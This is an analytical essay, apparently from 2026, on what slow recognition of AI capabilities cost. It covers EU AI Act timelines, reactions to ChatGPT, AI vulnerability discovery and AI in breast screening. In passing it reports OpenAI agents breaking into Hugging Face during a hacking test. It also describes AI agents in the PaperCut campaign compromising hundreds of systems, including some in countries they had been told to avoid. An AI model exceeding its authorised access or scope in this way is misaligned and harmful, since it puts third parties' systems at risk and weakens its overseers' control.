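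Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of European policy, thinks the critics have misread the history. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) points out that several organisations had told the Commission about the gap by August 2021, and that the Council was working on it well before ChatGPT. In Uuk's view, ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk argues that no first draft can anticipate everything, so a legislative process should be judged by whether it can correct the draft, and this one did. The Act also left room for later corrections by setting up an AI Office, which now has more than 125 staff, and by putting the details into a code of practice that officials can revise without reopening the law. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft the code.

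Uuk is right that the EU had noticed general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, and the dates strongly support this. But Uuk describes the Slovenian text as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, without mentioning that the treatment was an exemption. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described it as an exclusion at the time. Uuk also helped shape the final provisions and so has a stake in their reputation. Corporate Europe Observatory likewise has a stake in showing that lobbyists win.

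The lobbying evidence has limits too. Meetings don't measure influence, and Parliament may have dropped the high-risk proposal because Voss's objection was a good one. Corporate Europe Observatory itself also describes an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies in 2022, before the Council took its position that December.

ChatGPT seems to have raised general-purpose AI's importance to legislators more than their awareness of it. Before November 2022, the draft law set weak duties for general-purpose AI and postponed the details. A year later, it had a separate chapter on the subject with its own enforcement body. The EU was also lucky. Berkman Klein Center's *The EU AI Act* notes that ChatGPT arrived while Parliament was still deliberating, and asks how often legislators can count on such timing. If the EU had worked faster and passed the Slovenian version in early 2022, the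 law would have exempted these models outright.

### How much sooner could the duties have applied?

Late recognition can't have delayed the EU's rules by the full 30 months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. For the duties to apply 30 months sooner on the same legislative timetable, the Commission would have had to propose the Act in October 2018, well before GPT-3 existed.

A more realistic estimate uses the time the process actually took, which was a little over 51 months from the Commission's proposal to the first duties on models. Suppose GPT-3 had prompted the Commission to propose a separate law for models within six months, by the end of November 2020. At the same pace, duties would have applied in March 2025, about five months earlier than they did.

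The Commission could also have included a chapter on general-purpose models in the AI Act it published in April 2021. Parliament would then have had less to argue about and might have settled its position in December 2022, when the Council did, rather than in June 2023. If the final negotiations had still taken six months, the duties would have applied around February 2025, six months earlier than they did. This estimate is probably generous, because Parliament was also divided over facial recognition. If that dispute alone would have delayed its position until June, the duties would have applied no earlier.

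The EU gave up more time through deliberate choices than it plausibly lost through disbelief, although these estimates are rough and a frightened legislature might have moved much faster. Companies had a year between the Act's entry into force and their first duties, and then another year before anyone could fine them. Drafting rules early doesn't guarantee that they apply early. The rules for high-risk uses were at the centre of the 2021 proposal, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. The rules on models, which were added late, therefore apply more than two years before the high-risk rules that the Commission started with.

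The harms that people associated with ChatGPT in its first year included invented legal precedents, defamation, and disputes over copyright and privacy. Even if the duties had taken effect six months earlier, they would have come too late to prevent any of these, and they fit some of them poorly. A published summary of training content helps an author who wants to sue, but it wouldn't have stopped a lawyer from filing fictional cases that ChatGPT had supplied, especially as OpenAI already warned users that the chatbot made things up.

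The Act's strictest duties might not have covered these models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, roughly 30 times fewer. Its provider would have had to document the model but would not, by default, have had to test it for dangerous abilities or report incidents.

The best candidate for a preventable harm came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act with Tudorache, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao Ya, Yicai, 2026). If the whole timetable had been six months earlier, the AI Office could have used its powers from February to demand documents or access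 to OpenAI's models.

Earlier powers might have reduced the chance of the break-in a little, but a stronger claim would be hard to defend. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so with earlier powers it might well have been asking questions by the spring. But it would also have had to ask specifically about the security of internal tests, and to get OpenAI to change them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that legal experts also dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents at all.

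Disbelief explains only part of even this small delay. The Slovenian text and the objections to the French one concerned who should bear the burden, and neither depended on doubting what the models could do. The Commission's draft of April 2021 is a better example of late recognition, because GPT-3 had been public for almost a year and covering it would have taken little effort. Clarke and colleagues had suggested a precaution that would have taken even less: letting the Commission add high-risk uses outside the eight listed areas. This would have committed the EU to nothing if GPT-3 had turned out to be a dead end.

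The remaining harm is harder to quantify. Negotiators settled the most disputed rules in the last hours of the process and left much of the detail to a code of practice, which appeared on 10 July 2025, only about three weeks before the duties applied. Companies that wanted to comply spent most of the preparation period without a final version of the code. An earlier start would probably have avoided some of that, but negotiators might well have written a 2021 chapter for models like GPT-3 and had to revise it anyway.

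### Counting the days

Other governments reacted to ChatGPT at very different speeds. The table shows the official date of each response and how many days it came after ChatGPT's release and after the GPT-3 paper, which was published 916 days before ChatGPT's release.

| Response | Date | Days from ChatGPT | Days from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's privacy regulator orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | 30 March 2023 | 120 | 1,036 |
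| China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 132 | 1,048 |
| China publishes the final rules | 13 July 2023 | 225 | 1,141 |
| China's rules take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 | 1,174 |
| US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 | 1,250 |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 8 December 2023 | 373 | 1,289 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | 1,892 |
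| The Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | 2,257 |

A count on the forum LessWrong puts China's draft about 170 days after ChatGPT's release. That looks like a mistake, since the draft came out on 11 April 2023, 132 days after the release. Some documents date the EU agreement to 9 December because the talks ended late at night.

The EU took about three times as long as Italy to reach its first milestone counting from ChatGPT, but only a quarter longer counting from GPT-3, because most of the wait in both cases came before ChatGPT. Which count is fairer depends on what the government was responding to. Italy's regulator issued its order on the grounds that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data on such a scale and did not check users' ages. No mass-market chatbot existed in 2020 for such an order to cover, so the 120 days Italy took after ChatGPT are the better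 measure. The EU and China were writing rules for a kind of model and could have started in 2020, so the count from GPT-3 is fairer for them.

Italy was also fast because it didn't need a new law. The EU's data protection rules had applied since 2018, and the regulator could use them as soon as it was convinced it should act. OpenAI blocked Italian users, added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and restored the service on 28 April. Italy therefore had a working countermeasure, at least for privacy, within five months of ChatGPT's release.

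The American order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Biden's successor revoked it in January 2025. By the end of 2023, Congress had held many hearings and dinners with technology executives but had passed no law on these models. An earlier start might have helped legislators understand the subject, but there is little sign that they would have agreed on what to do about it.

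### New York City's schools

Schools had to react even faster than governments, because students could use ChatGPT for homework on the day it came out. In early January 2023, about five weeks after the launch, New York City's education department confirmed that it had blocked ChatGPT on the devices and networks of the largest school system in the United States. The department cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of ChatGPT's content. Individual schools could ask for access to teach about AI.

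On 18 May, about four and a half months later, the schools chancellor, David Banks, announced a reversal. In an article for the education news site Chalkbeat, Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had led the department to overlook what AI could do for students and teachers, and promised schools examples of how to use it.

Language models had been able to write a passable school essay since 2020. A department that had taken this seriously could have prepared advice on homework and exams before the first student handed in an essay by ChatGPT, so the case passes the first half of the counterfactual test quite easily. The second half is less certain. Nobody had good evidence in 2022 about which uses of AI help children to learn, so early advice might have been poor. Students could still open ChatGPT on a phone or a home computer, so the block mainly affected those who relied on the school's equipment.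 The delay probably caused a few months of confusion for teachers and unequal access for students, and the department could end the block without a new law.

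## What did slow acceptance of AI hacking ability cost defenders?

Software defenders probably lost some months to slow acceptance of AI's hacking ability, time they could have spent hiring engineers, paying volunteer developers and speeding up their updates. The delay explains little of the huge backlog of unfixed flaws that built up in 2026, because AI became good at finding flaws only shortly before the backlog appeared, and defenders had neglected most of the useful preparations for years for reasons unrelated to AI.

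### The signs before April 2026

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Early language models could exploit some vulnerabilities but were poor at finding them. In April 2024 researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested GPT-4 on 15 publicly known vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without the descriptions.

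Evidence that AI could find serious flaws by itself began to appear that November. Much of it came from agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

| Date | Public sign | What defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Google's Big Sleep agent finds a serious flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers | SQLite's developers fix it the same day, before any official release contains it |
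| July 2025 | Google says Big Sleep has found another SQLite flaw, which attackers were preparing to use | SQLite's developers fix it before the attack |
| August 2025 | In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA, seven teams' automated systems find 54 planted flaws, patch 43 of them and find 18 real ones | DARPA has the teams publish their systems, and offers $1.4 million for adapting them to critical infrastructure |
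| November 2025 | Anthropic discloses that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations | Anthropic bans the accounts and notifies the targets |
| January 2026 | The security start-up AISLE gets the credit for all 12 flaws in a security update to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | OpenSSL's developers fix them |
| February 2026 | Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software | Mozilla works with Anthropic and fixes 22 flaws in Firefox |

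Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in May 2025 that attackers were already exploiting newly published flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time further. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The revision raised the implied yearly increase from roughly threefold to almost sixfold.

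Defenders generally dealt well with individual flaws, but very few organisations prepared for thousands of reports. DARPA at least started early, announcing its challenge in August 2023, before there was good public evidence that AI could do the task.

Many maintainers of open-source software, who are often unpaid, had good reason for doubt because chatbots had made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, received so many of these that he stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. But he didn't dismiss AI altogether. A few months earlier, a researcher had sent him a long list of possible problems found with AI tools, and the curl team had fixed dozens of them.

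### Mythos Preview and its sceptics

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

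Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large American banks to a meeting in Washington about the risk. Some developers also took the announcement seriously from the start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare.

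Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Gary Marcus, the critic who had collected GPT-3's failures in 2020, argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had switched off a protection that attackers would face in real life. He added that openly available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. Marcus still called the demonstration proof that "we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order", but denied that it was an immediate threat.

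In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected mainly to the idea that the ability was new. He pointed to the GPT-4 study (which he credited to IBM) and to the 500 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. Mythos had scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which he considered solid but incremental progress. The gain can also look larger, since Mythos failed only about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Newport accepted that language models had created significant security problems for years, but argued that nobody yet had evidence that Mythos had significantly changed the situation.

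In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, posted on 13 April, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Anthropic's announcement "very much a PR play". But he also wrote that the new models were better at attacking and could turn flaws into working attacks without human help, and that everyone who was panicking was "correct about the problem". He had no doubt about the sea change, but couldn't say whether it had happened six months earlier, had just happened or was six months away.

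Four days later, Schneier and David Lie added in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had not published the model's rate of false alarms. Without it, they argued, outsiders could not tell whether the examples were typical. They also saw no reason to believe that Mythos was unique. By June, Schneier had gone further, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

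All three sceptics therefore accepted that AI could find serious flaws, but disputed how special Mythos was. Much of their case relied on an experiment by AISLE, in which small, cheap models found some of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had advertised. But AISLE had shown those models the faulty code directly, often with hints, while Mythos had to search whole programs. A reader of Newport's essay pointed this out, quoting AISLE's own statement that the small models' results were an upper limit on what they would achieve alone. AISLE also sells AI security tools, so it had a commercial reason to show that Mythos isn't needed.

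The best independent evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute, and it gave each side some support. On the easier hacking puzzles, Mythos did about as well as other leading models, as UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes. It did much better than they did at long attacks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

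The simulation was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute could conclude only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an industrial site. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later, a newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also well above the earlier trend, so Schneier was right that Anthropic would not be alone for long. His flat denial in June still seems too strong. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

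It's hard to show that this scepticism delayed anyone. The claim that cheap public models could find the same flaws gave defenders a reason to hurry, since attackers had those models too. A manager who saw only the word "hype" might have concluded that there was no need to hurry, but there is no good evidence of how many did.

In *AI Vulnerability Finding* on 2 November, Schneier (2026) quoted a comment that people had found 3% of all critical security bugs in recorded history within the past month, and wrote, "It is a new world out there." He had predicted such a change in April and had been unsure only of its date, so this was not much of a reversal.

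### Why finding flaws faster than fixing them is dangerous

A software vulnerability becomes dangerous when someone discovers it and stays dangerous until it is repaired. If one model can find a flaw, somebody else with a similar model can probably find it too. Even a fix can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the developers changed. Customers who haven't installed the fix are then at greater risk than before.

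Suppose a volunteer team can fix five flaws a week and receives reports of three, so it has no backlog. Then AI raises the number of valid reports to 15 a week. The backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 200 after 20 weeks, at which point a newly reported flaw waits 40 weeks for a fix. If the team had doubled its capacity beforehand, the backlog would be 100 and the wait would be ten weeks, a quarter as long.

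The wait matters because researchers, by convention, publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or, if the developers patch it sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The original team in the example would start missing the 90-day deadline in the seventh week, but with twice the capacity it would keep up until the 26th.

Schneier notes that defenders do have one advantage, because they only need to find a flaw, which is easier for AI than both finding it and turning it into a working attack. He expects this advantage to shrink as stronger models reach the public. In the long run, developers could use such models to remove flaws before releasing their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that software will be far more secure as a result, but describes the present as a risky interim period in which people discover vulnerabilities quickly and patch them slowly.

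### How the backlog grew

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, saw this problem in April. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*. His industry already had many flaws that it was not fixing. When Mythos launched, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched.

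By 22 May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects, and as far as Anthropic knew, they had patched 97 of them (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

Work was piling up both for the people checking flaws and for the maintainers fixing them. People at Anthropic or an outside security firm normally reproduced a flaw, checked how serious it was and wrote an explanation before reporting it. Anthropic skipped these steps for 1,129 of the flaws it reported, because the maintainers had asked to receive them directly. Either way, the maintainers had to design a fix, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic also gave less worrying reasons for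 the low number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it.

The backlog had grown by around the start of September, nearly five months after the launch. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, but Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Another 2,096 were with maintainers but not confirmed as fixed, up from about 1,500 in May. Even if the dashboard's 219 extra fixes all came from this group, it still grew by about a quarter.

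But the total of 26,153 exaggerates the danger. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of the findings in the ledger, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Of the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. At curl, five reported vulnerabilities turned out to be one. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but Garrity's figures come from Anthropic's own records. They show how much work AI leaves for people, who have to examine the false alarms too, but as Garrity also says, they don't show that AI is bad at finding flaws.

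The number of software vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that this was more than double the total for 2025. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update. Many public vulnerabilities already have a fix, so these figures don't measure the backlog of unfixed flaws, but organisations still have to test and install each fix.

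Some of this growth would have happened without better AI. The yearly count had risen roughly 20%, from about 40,000 in 2024 to about 48,000 in 2025. Another 20% rise would have brought the 2026 total to around 58,000. At least 42,000 more than that had appeared with seven weeks of the year left. AI is probably the main reason, but nobody has measured precisely how much of the excess it caused. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

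The flood may not keep growing. On 9 November, the technology news site The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, saw signs that the flood had peaked. He was well placed to judge this for one very large project, but about a week later news broke of a major flaw in Java, a programming language that most large companies use.

### Contractors, break-ins and outages

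Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. Only the extra cost of rushing the work counts as a cost of late recognition, because the bank would have had to fix the flaws eventually. For example, if contractors charge $130 for work that permanent staff could have done earlier for $100, the extra cost is $30. The bank's actual extra cost is not public.

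The PaperCut break-ins caused more direct harm. PaperCut makes software that schools, offices and libraries use to manage printing. According to Beazley Security (2026), attackers were using two flaws in the software by 26 August, before the company had a patch. PaperCut issued an emergency patch on Thursday 27 August, but researchers found a way around it. Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) reports that PaperCut urged customers to install a second patch the next day.

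On Monday 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used AI to build a new attack from published information. GreyNoise, a security company, reconstructed the events from its own monitoring in *AI orchestrated campaign against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026). The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in just under four hours. On Tuesday, hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations within 26 seconds. By the end of Wednesday they had compromised at least 440 systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the systems were in education.

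The agents were less successful once inside. They took login details from 280 of the systems but gained full control of only 12 organisations' networks, and in at least one case an ordinary security filter stopped them. They also broke into systems in several countries the attacker had told them to avoid. GreyNoise did not know whether the attacker planned to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access to others.

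The attacker ran the agents with a publicly available OpenAI tool and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so keeping Mythos from the public could not have prevented this attack. Faster updates might have protected later victims, but not the first ones, who had no patch to install. An organisation that installed the second patch over the weekend had probably fixed the flaw before the main wave on Tuesday, while one that waited for its usual monthly update had not. Schools had reason to take PaperCut's patches seriously whatever they believed about AI, because criminal groups had attacked the same software in 2023.

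Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. Hendrix and Faler write that these failures suggest the rush to patch is breaking things. Official accounts support a narrower claim. According to the Associated Press, the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found. The companies and the government reported no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

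So hurried patching is known to have caused at most one of these outages. Accepting AI's hacking ability earlier might have given the NSA more time to test its patches. It could also have led to a similar failure sooner, because any large organisation that changes many old systems quickly is likely to break some of them.

### What defenders could have done in 2024 or 2025

The most plausibly avoidable loss was earlier funding for open-source maintainers, which would have been cheap and could have helped within months. After launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic formed a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through bug reports. Technology companies could have paid for much more of this help after the DARPA final in August 2025, which would have given new staff about eight months to learn the code before Glasswing launched.

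But these companies already had strong reasons to fund maintainers. In March 2024 a developer found a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a small compression tool that much of the internet depends on. The person who planted it had spent years gaining the trust of the tool's only maintainer, who was overworked. If the industry did not fund maintainers properly afterwards, disbelief in AI can explain only part of the failure.

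Comparing developers also suggests that having staff to fix flaws mattered more than accepting that AI could find them. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool based on its public model Opus 4.7, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were mostly paying engineers to fix their own code. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of them believed the reports and wanted to act on them but did not have time.

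Earlier acceptance could more plausibly have helped by prompting faster updates. A school or hospital that believed the British warning of May 2025 could have started installing urgent patches automatically, which would have reduced the danger from both AI and ordinary attacks. But automatic installation spreads bad patches just as fast. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, so it was reasonable for administrators to prefer testing first. They could still have practised installing urgent patches within a day or two.

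Replacing old software would have made the greatest difference but takes the longest. In February 2024 the White House urged developers to adopt programming languages that rule out many common flaws. But large organisations often need years to replace a central system, and an organisation that started then would probably still have had most of its old code in April 2026. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to keep struggling with ageing systems as AI finds more flaws in them.

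An organisation that used the best available AI tools throughout would have removed some flaws early, but those tools could not find most of the flaws until shortly before everyone else heard about them. In 2024 Big Sleep found one serious flaw in SQLite, which Google presented as a first. The systems in DARPA's 2025 final found 18 real flaws. A general-purpose model first found hundreds in February 2026, about two months before Mythos found thousands.

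Most of the backlog would therefore have come anyway. The example above suggests that about half of it would have remained even if companies had made the extraordinary decision to double the number of people fixing open-source software in response to the evidence of 2025. But the waits for fixes would have been much shorter, giving attackers less time to exploit the flaws. The extra waiting is probably the largest real cost of slow acceptance here, though it is impossible to estimate reliably.

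### The cuts at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their computers, had about 3,300 staff at the start of 2025. It lost nearly a third of them that year through dismissals, buyouts and early retirement. The Trump administration wanted a smaller federal workforce and accused the agency of policing political speech in its work on election misinformation. Neither reason concerned AI's hacking ability.

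CISA's security work becomes more valuable when the number of vulnerabilities doubles. The agency tells organisations which flaws attackers are using, and scans the systems of schools, utilities and local governments for free. It also pays for the programme that gives each public vulnerability a standard number, and extended that programme's contract in April 2025 just before it was due to expire. A full staff could not have cleared the backlog, though, because CISA does not write patches for private companies.

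The PaperCut case shows how hard it is to trace harm to the cuts. On Monday 31 August, the first working day after PaperCut identified the two flaws, CISA added them to its list of flaws under attack, so this part of the agency was not slow. Warning hundreds of small organisations directly takes many more people. GreyNoise and its partners worked around the clock to notify the victims after the break-ins. A larger CISA might have reached some of the schools before the break-ins, but there is no way to know how many would have installed the patch in time.

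Experienced people were still leaving in the autumn of 2026. Hendrix and Faler note that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the branch that responds to vulnerabilities, left after nearly six years. Leiserson (2026) told two House subcommittees in his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, that the country needed Congress "to shore up our institutions" more than at any other time in his career.

For the organisations that rely on CISA, its staff cuts may well have mattered more than disbelief in AI hacking ability. An official fully convinced by the DARPA results in August 2025 would have had about a thousand fewer colleagues to act on the results, and could not have replaced those colleagues by April. The two causes may overlap slightly, because an administration more worried about AI hacking might have spared the teams that handle vulnerabilities.

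## What has slow acceptance of AI in science and medicine cost?

The best measurements of a medical benefit delayed by slow acceptance of AI come from breast screening. Health services that delayed using AI probably found some cancers later than they could have, although much of that time went into gathering evidence they needed. Biologists accepted almost immediately that AI could predict the shapes of proteins, yet governments made no binding rule on the risks of such tools. In mathematics, most forecasters badly underestimated what AI would prove by 2026, and the harm from that error is the hardest to measure.

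### The Swedish mammography trial

In January 2020, researchers at Google reported in Nature that an AI system read mammograms (breast X-rays) at least as accurately as radiologists. They had tested it on old images with known outcomes, so the study didn't show what would happen when radiologists used AI to screen women.

Fifteen months later, a Swedish team started a trial to find out. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) gives its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, the usual practice in much of Europe. In the second, AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two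 of them read it.

The researchers then had to wait two years to learn what each method had missed. Their main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These tend to be more aggressive than the cancers found at screening.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
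| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces them. The researchers had designed it to test whether AI would make interval cancers more than 20% more common, and they narrowly ruled that out.

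The difference in sensitivity was significant. Out of every 1,000 cancers, radiologists would find about 805 at screening with AI and about 738 without it, a difference of 67. A programme without AI would have to screen roughly 150,000 women to come across 1,000 cancers.

Counting those 67 women as saved from a missed cancer would be a mistake. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal in the two groups, but screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while only 0.21 fewer turned up in the following two years. The fall in these interval cancers therefore accounts for about one in seven of the extra detections, and it may be due to chance. Most of the others were probably cancers that a later screening would have caught. Some may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have troubled the woman, in which case finding them did harm by leading to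 needless treatment.

The trial can't separate these possibilities. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis. According to *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, researchers still debate how ordinary screening affects both. Any estimate of the lives lost to slow adoption is therefore a guess.

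### What the wait bought

An AI system can find more cancers simply by raising more alarms, but each false alarm means an anxious wait and further tests for a healthy woman. The 2020 study could not show how often radiologists working with AI would raise false alarms. The trial found no increase in false alarms, and found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that breast radiologists are in short supply.

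Some of this was known well before 2026. The team's first analysis, published in 2023, covered 80,033 women. The false alarm rate was 1.5% both with and without AI, and the workload was 44% lower with AI. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. A health service that believed these results could have adopted the method then, mainly to save radiologists' time. The benefit of waiting for the final results was learning that a large rise in missed cancers was unlikely, which mattered because most mammograms in the AI group had been read by a single radiologist, without a second to catch what the first missed.

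Problems with other medical AI give hospitals reason to wait. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outsiders tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it ranked the first as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

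Studies of AI in colonoscopy have had mixed results. In a randomised trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had got used to working with it. That was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed too. Sánchez, who chose the studies alone and did not try to find them all, treats the evidence of lost skill as only suggestive.

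Doctors' disbelief in AI may harm patients in ways that adoption figures don't show. In one randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. If the doctors ignored good advice, they were late to recognise what the model could do, and in a real clinic that would have harmed their patients. But written cases are tidier than real patients, and the trial can't show whether the doctors ignored good advice or asked the model the wrong questions.

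### How far screening programmes have adopted AI

Some health services didn't wait for the final results. By May 2025, at least six Swedish regions planned to introduce AI-supported mammography, including Skåne, where the trial took place (Sjödin, 2025). Lund University reported that many regions had started by early 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI transforms landscape in breast radiology* reports that Copenhagen's region uses AI in its regular programme, that two of Denmark's four other regions were preparing to, and that Australia and Iceland had chosen their suppliers.

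The early adopters seem to have done well. In Denmark, screening found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, up from 7.0, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women in Germany. Screening there found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and about the same number of women were called back. Neither comparison was randomised, and the German radiologists chose when to use the AI, which could have skewed the German result in either direction. Still, both gains are close to the Swedish one.

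Other countries are further behind. Norway is running its own study, NIPH's *AIMS Norway*, at ten breast centres. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October 2026, even though it was short of radiographers and demand was rising.

Official advice on using AI in breast screening conflicts. New Italian guidelines suggest using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers, which Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* calls a first in Europe. But the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, suggest giving AI to two readers and not replacing either reader with it. A programme that followed the Commission's advice would find more cancers but save much less of its radiologists' time.

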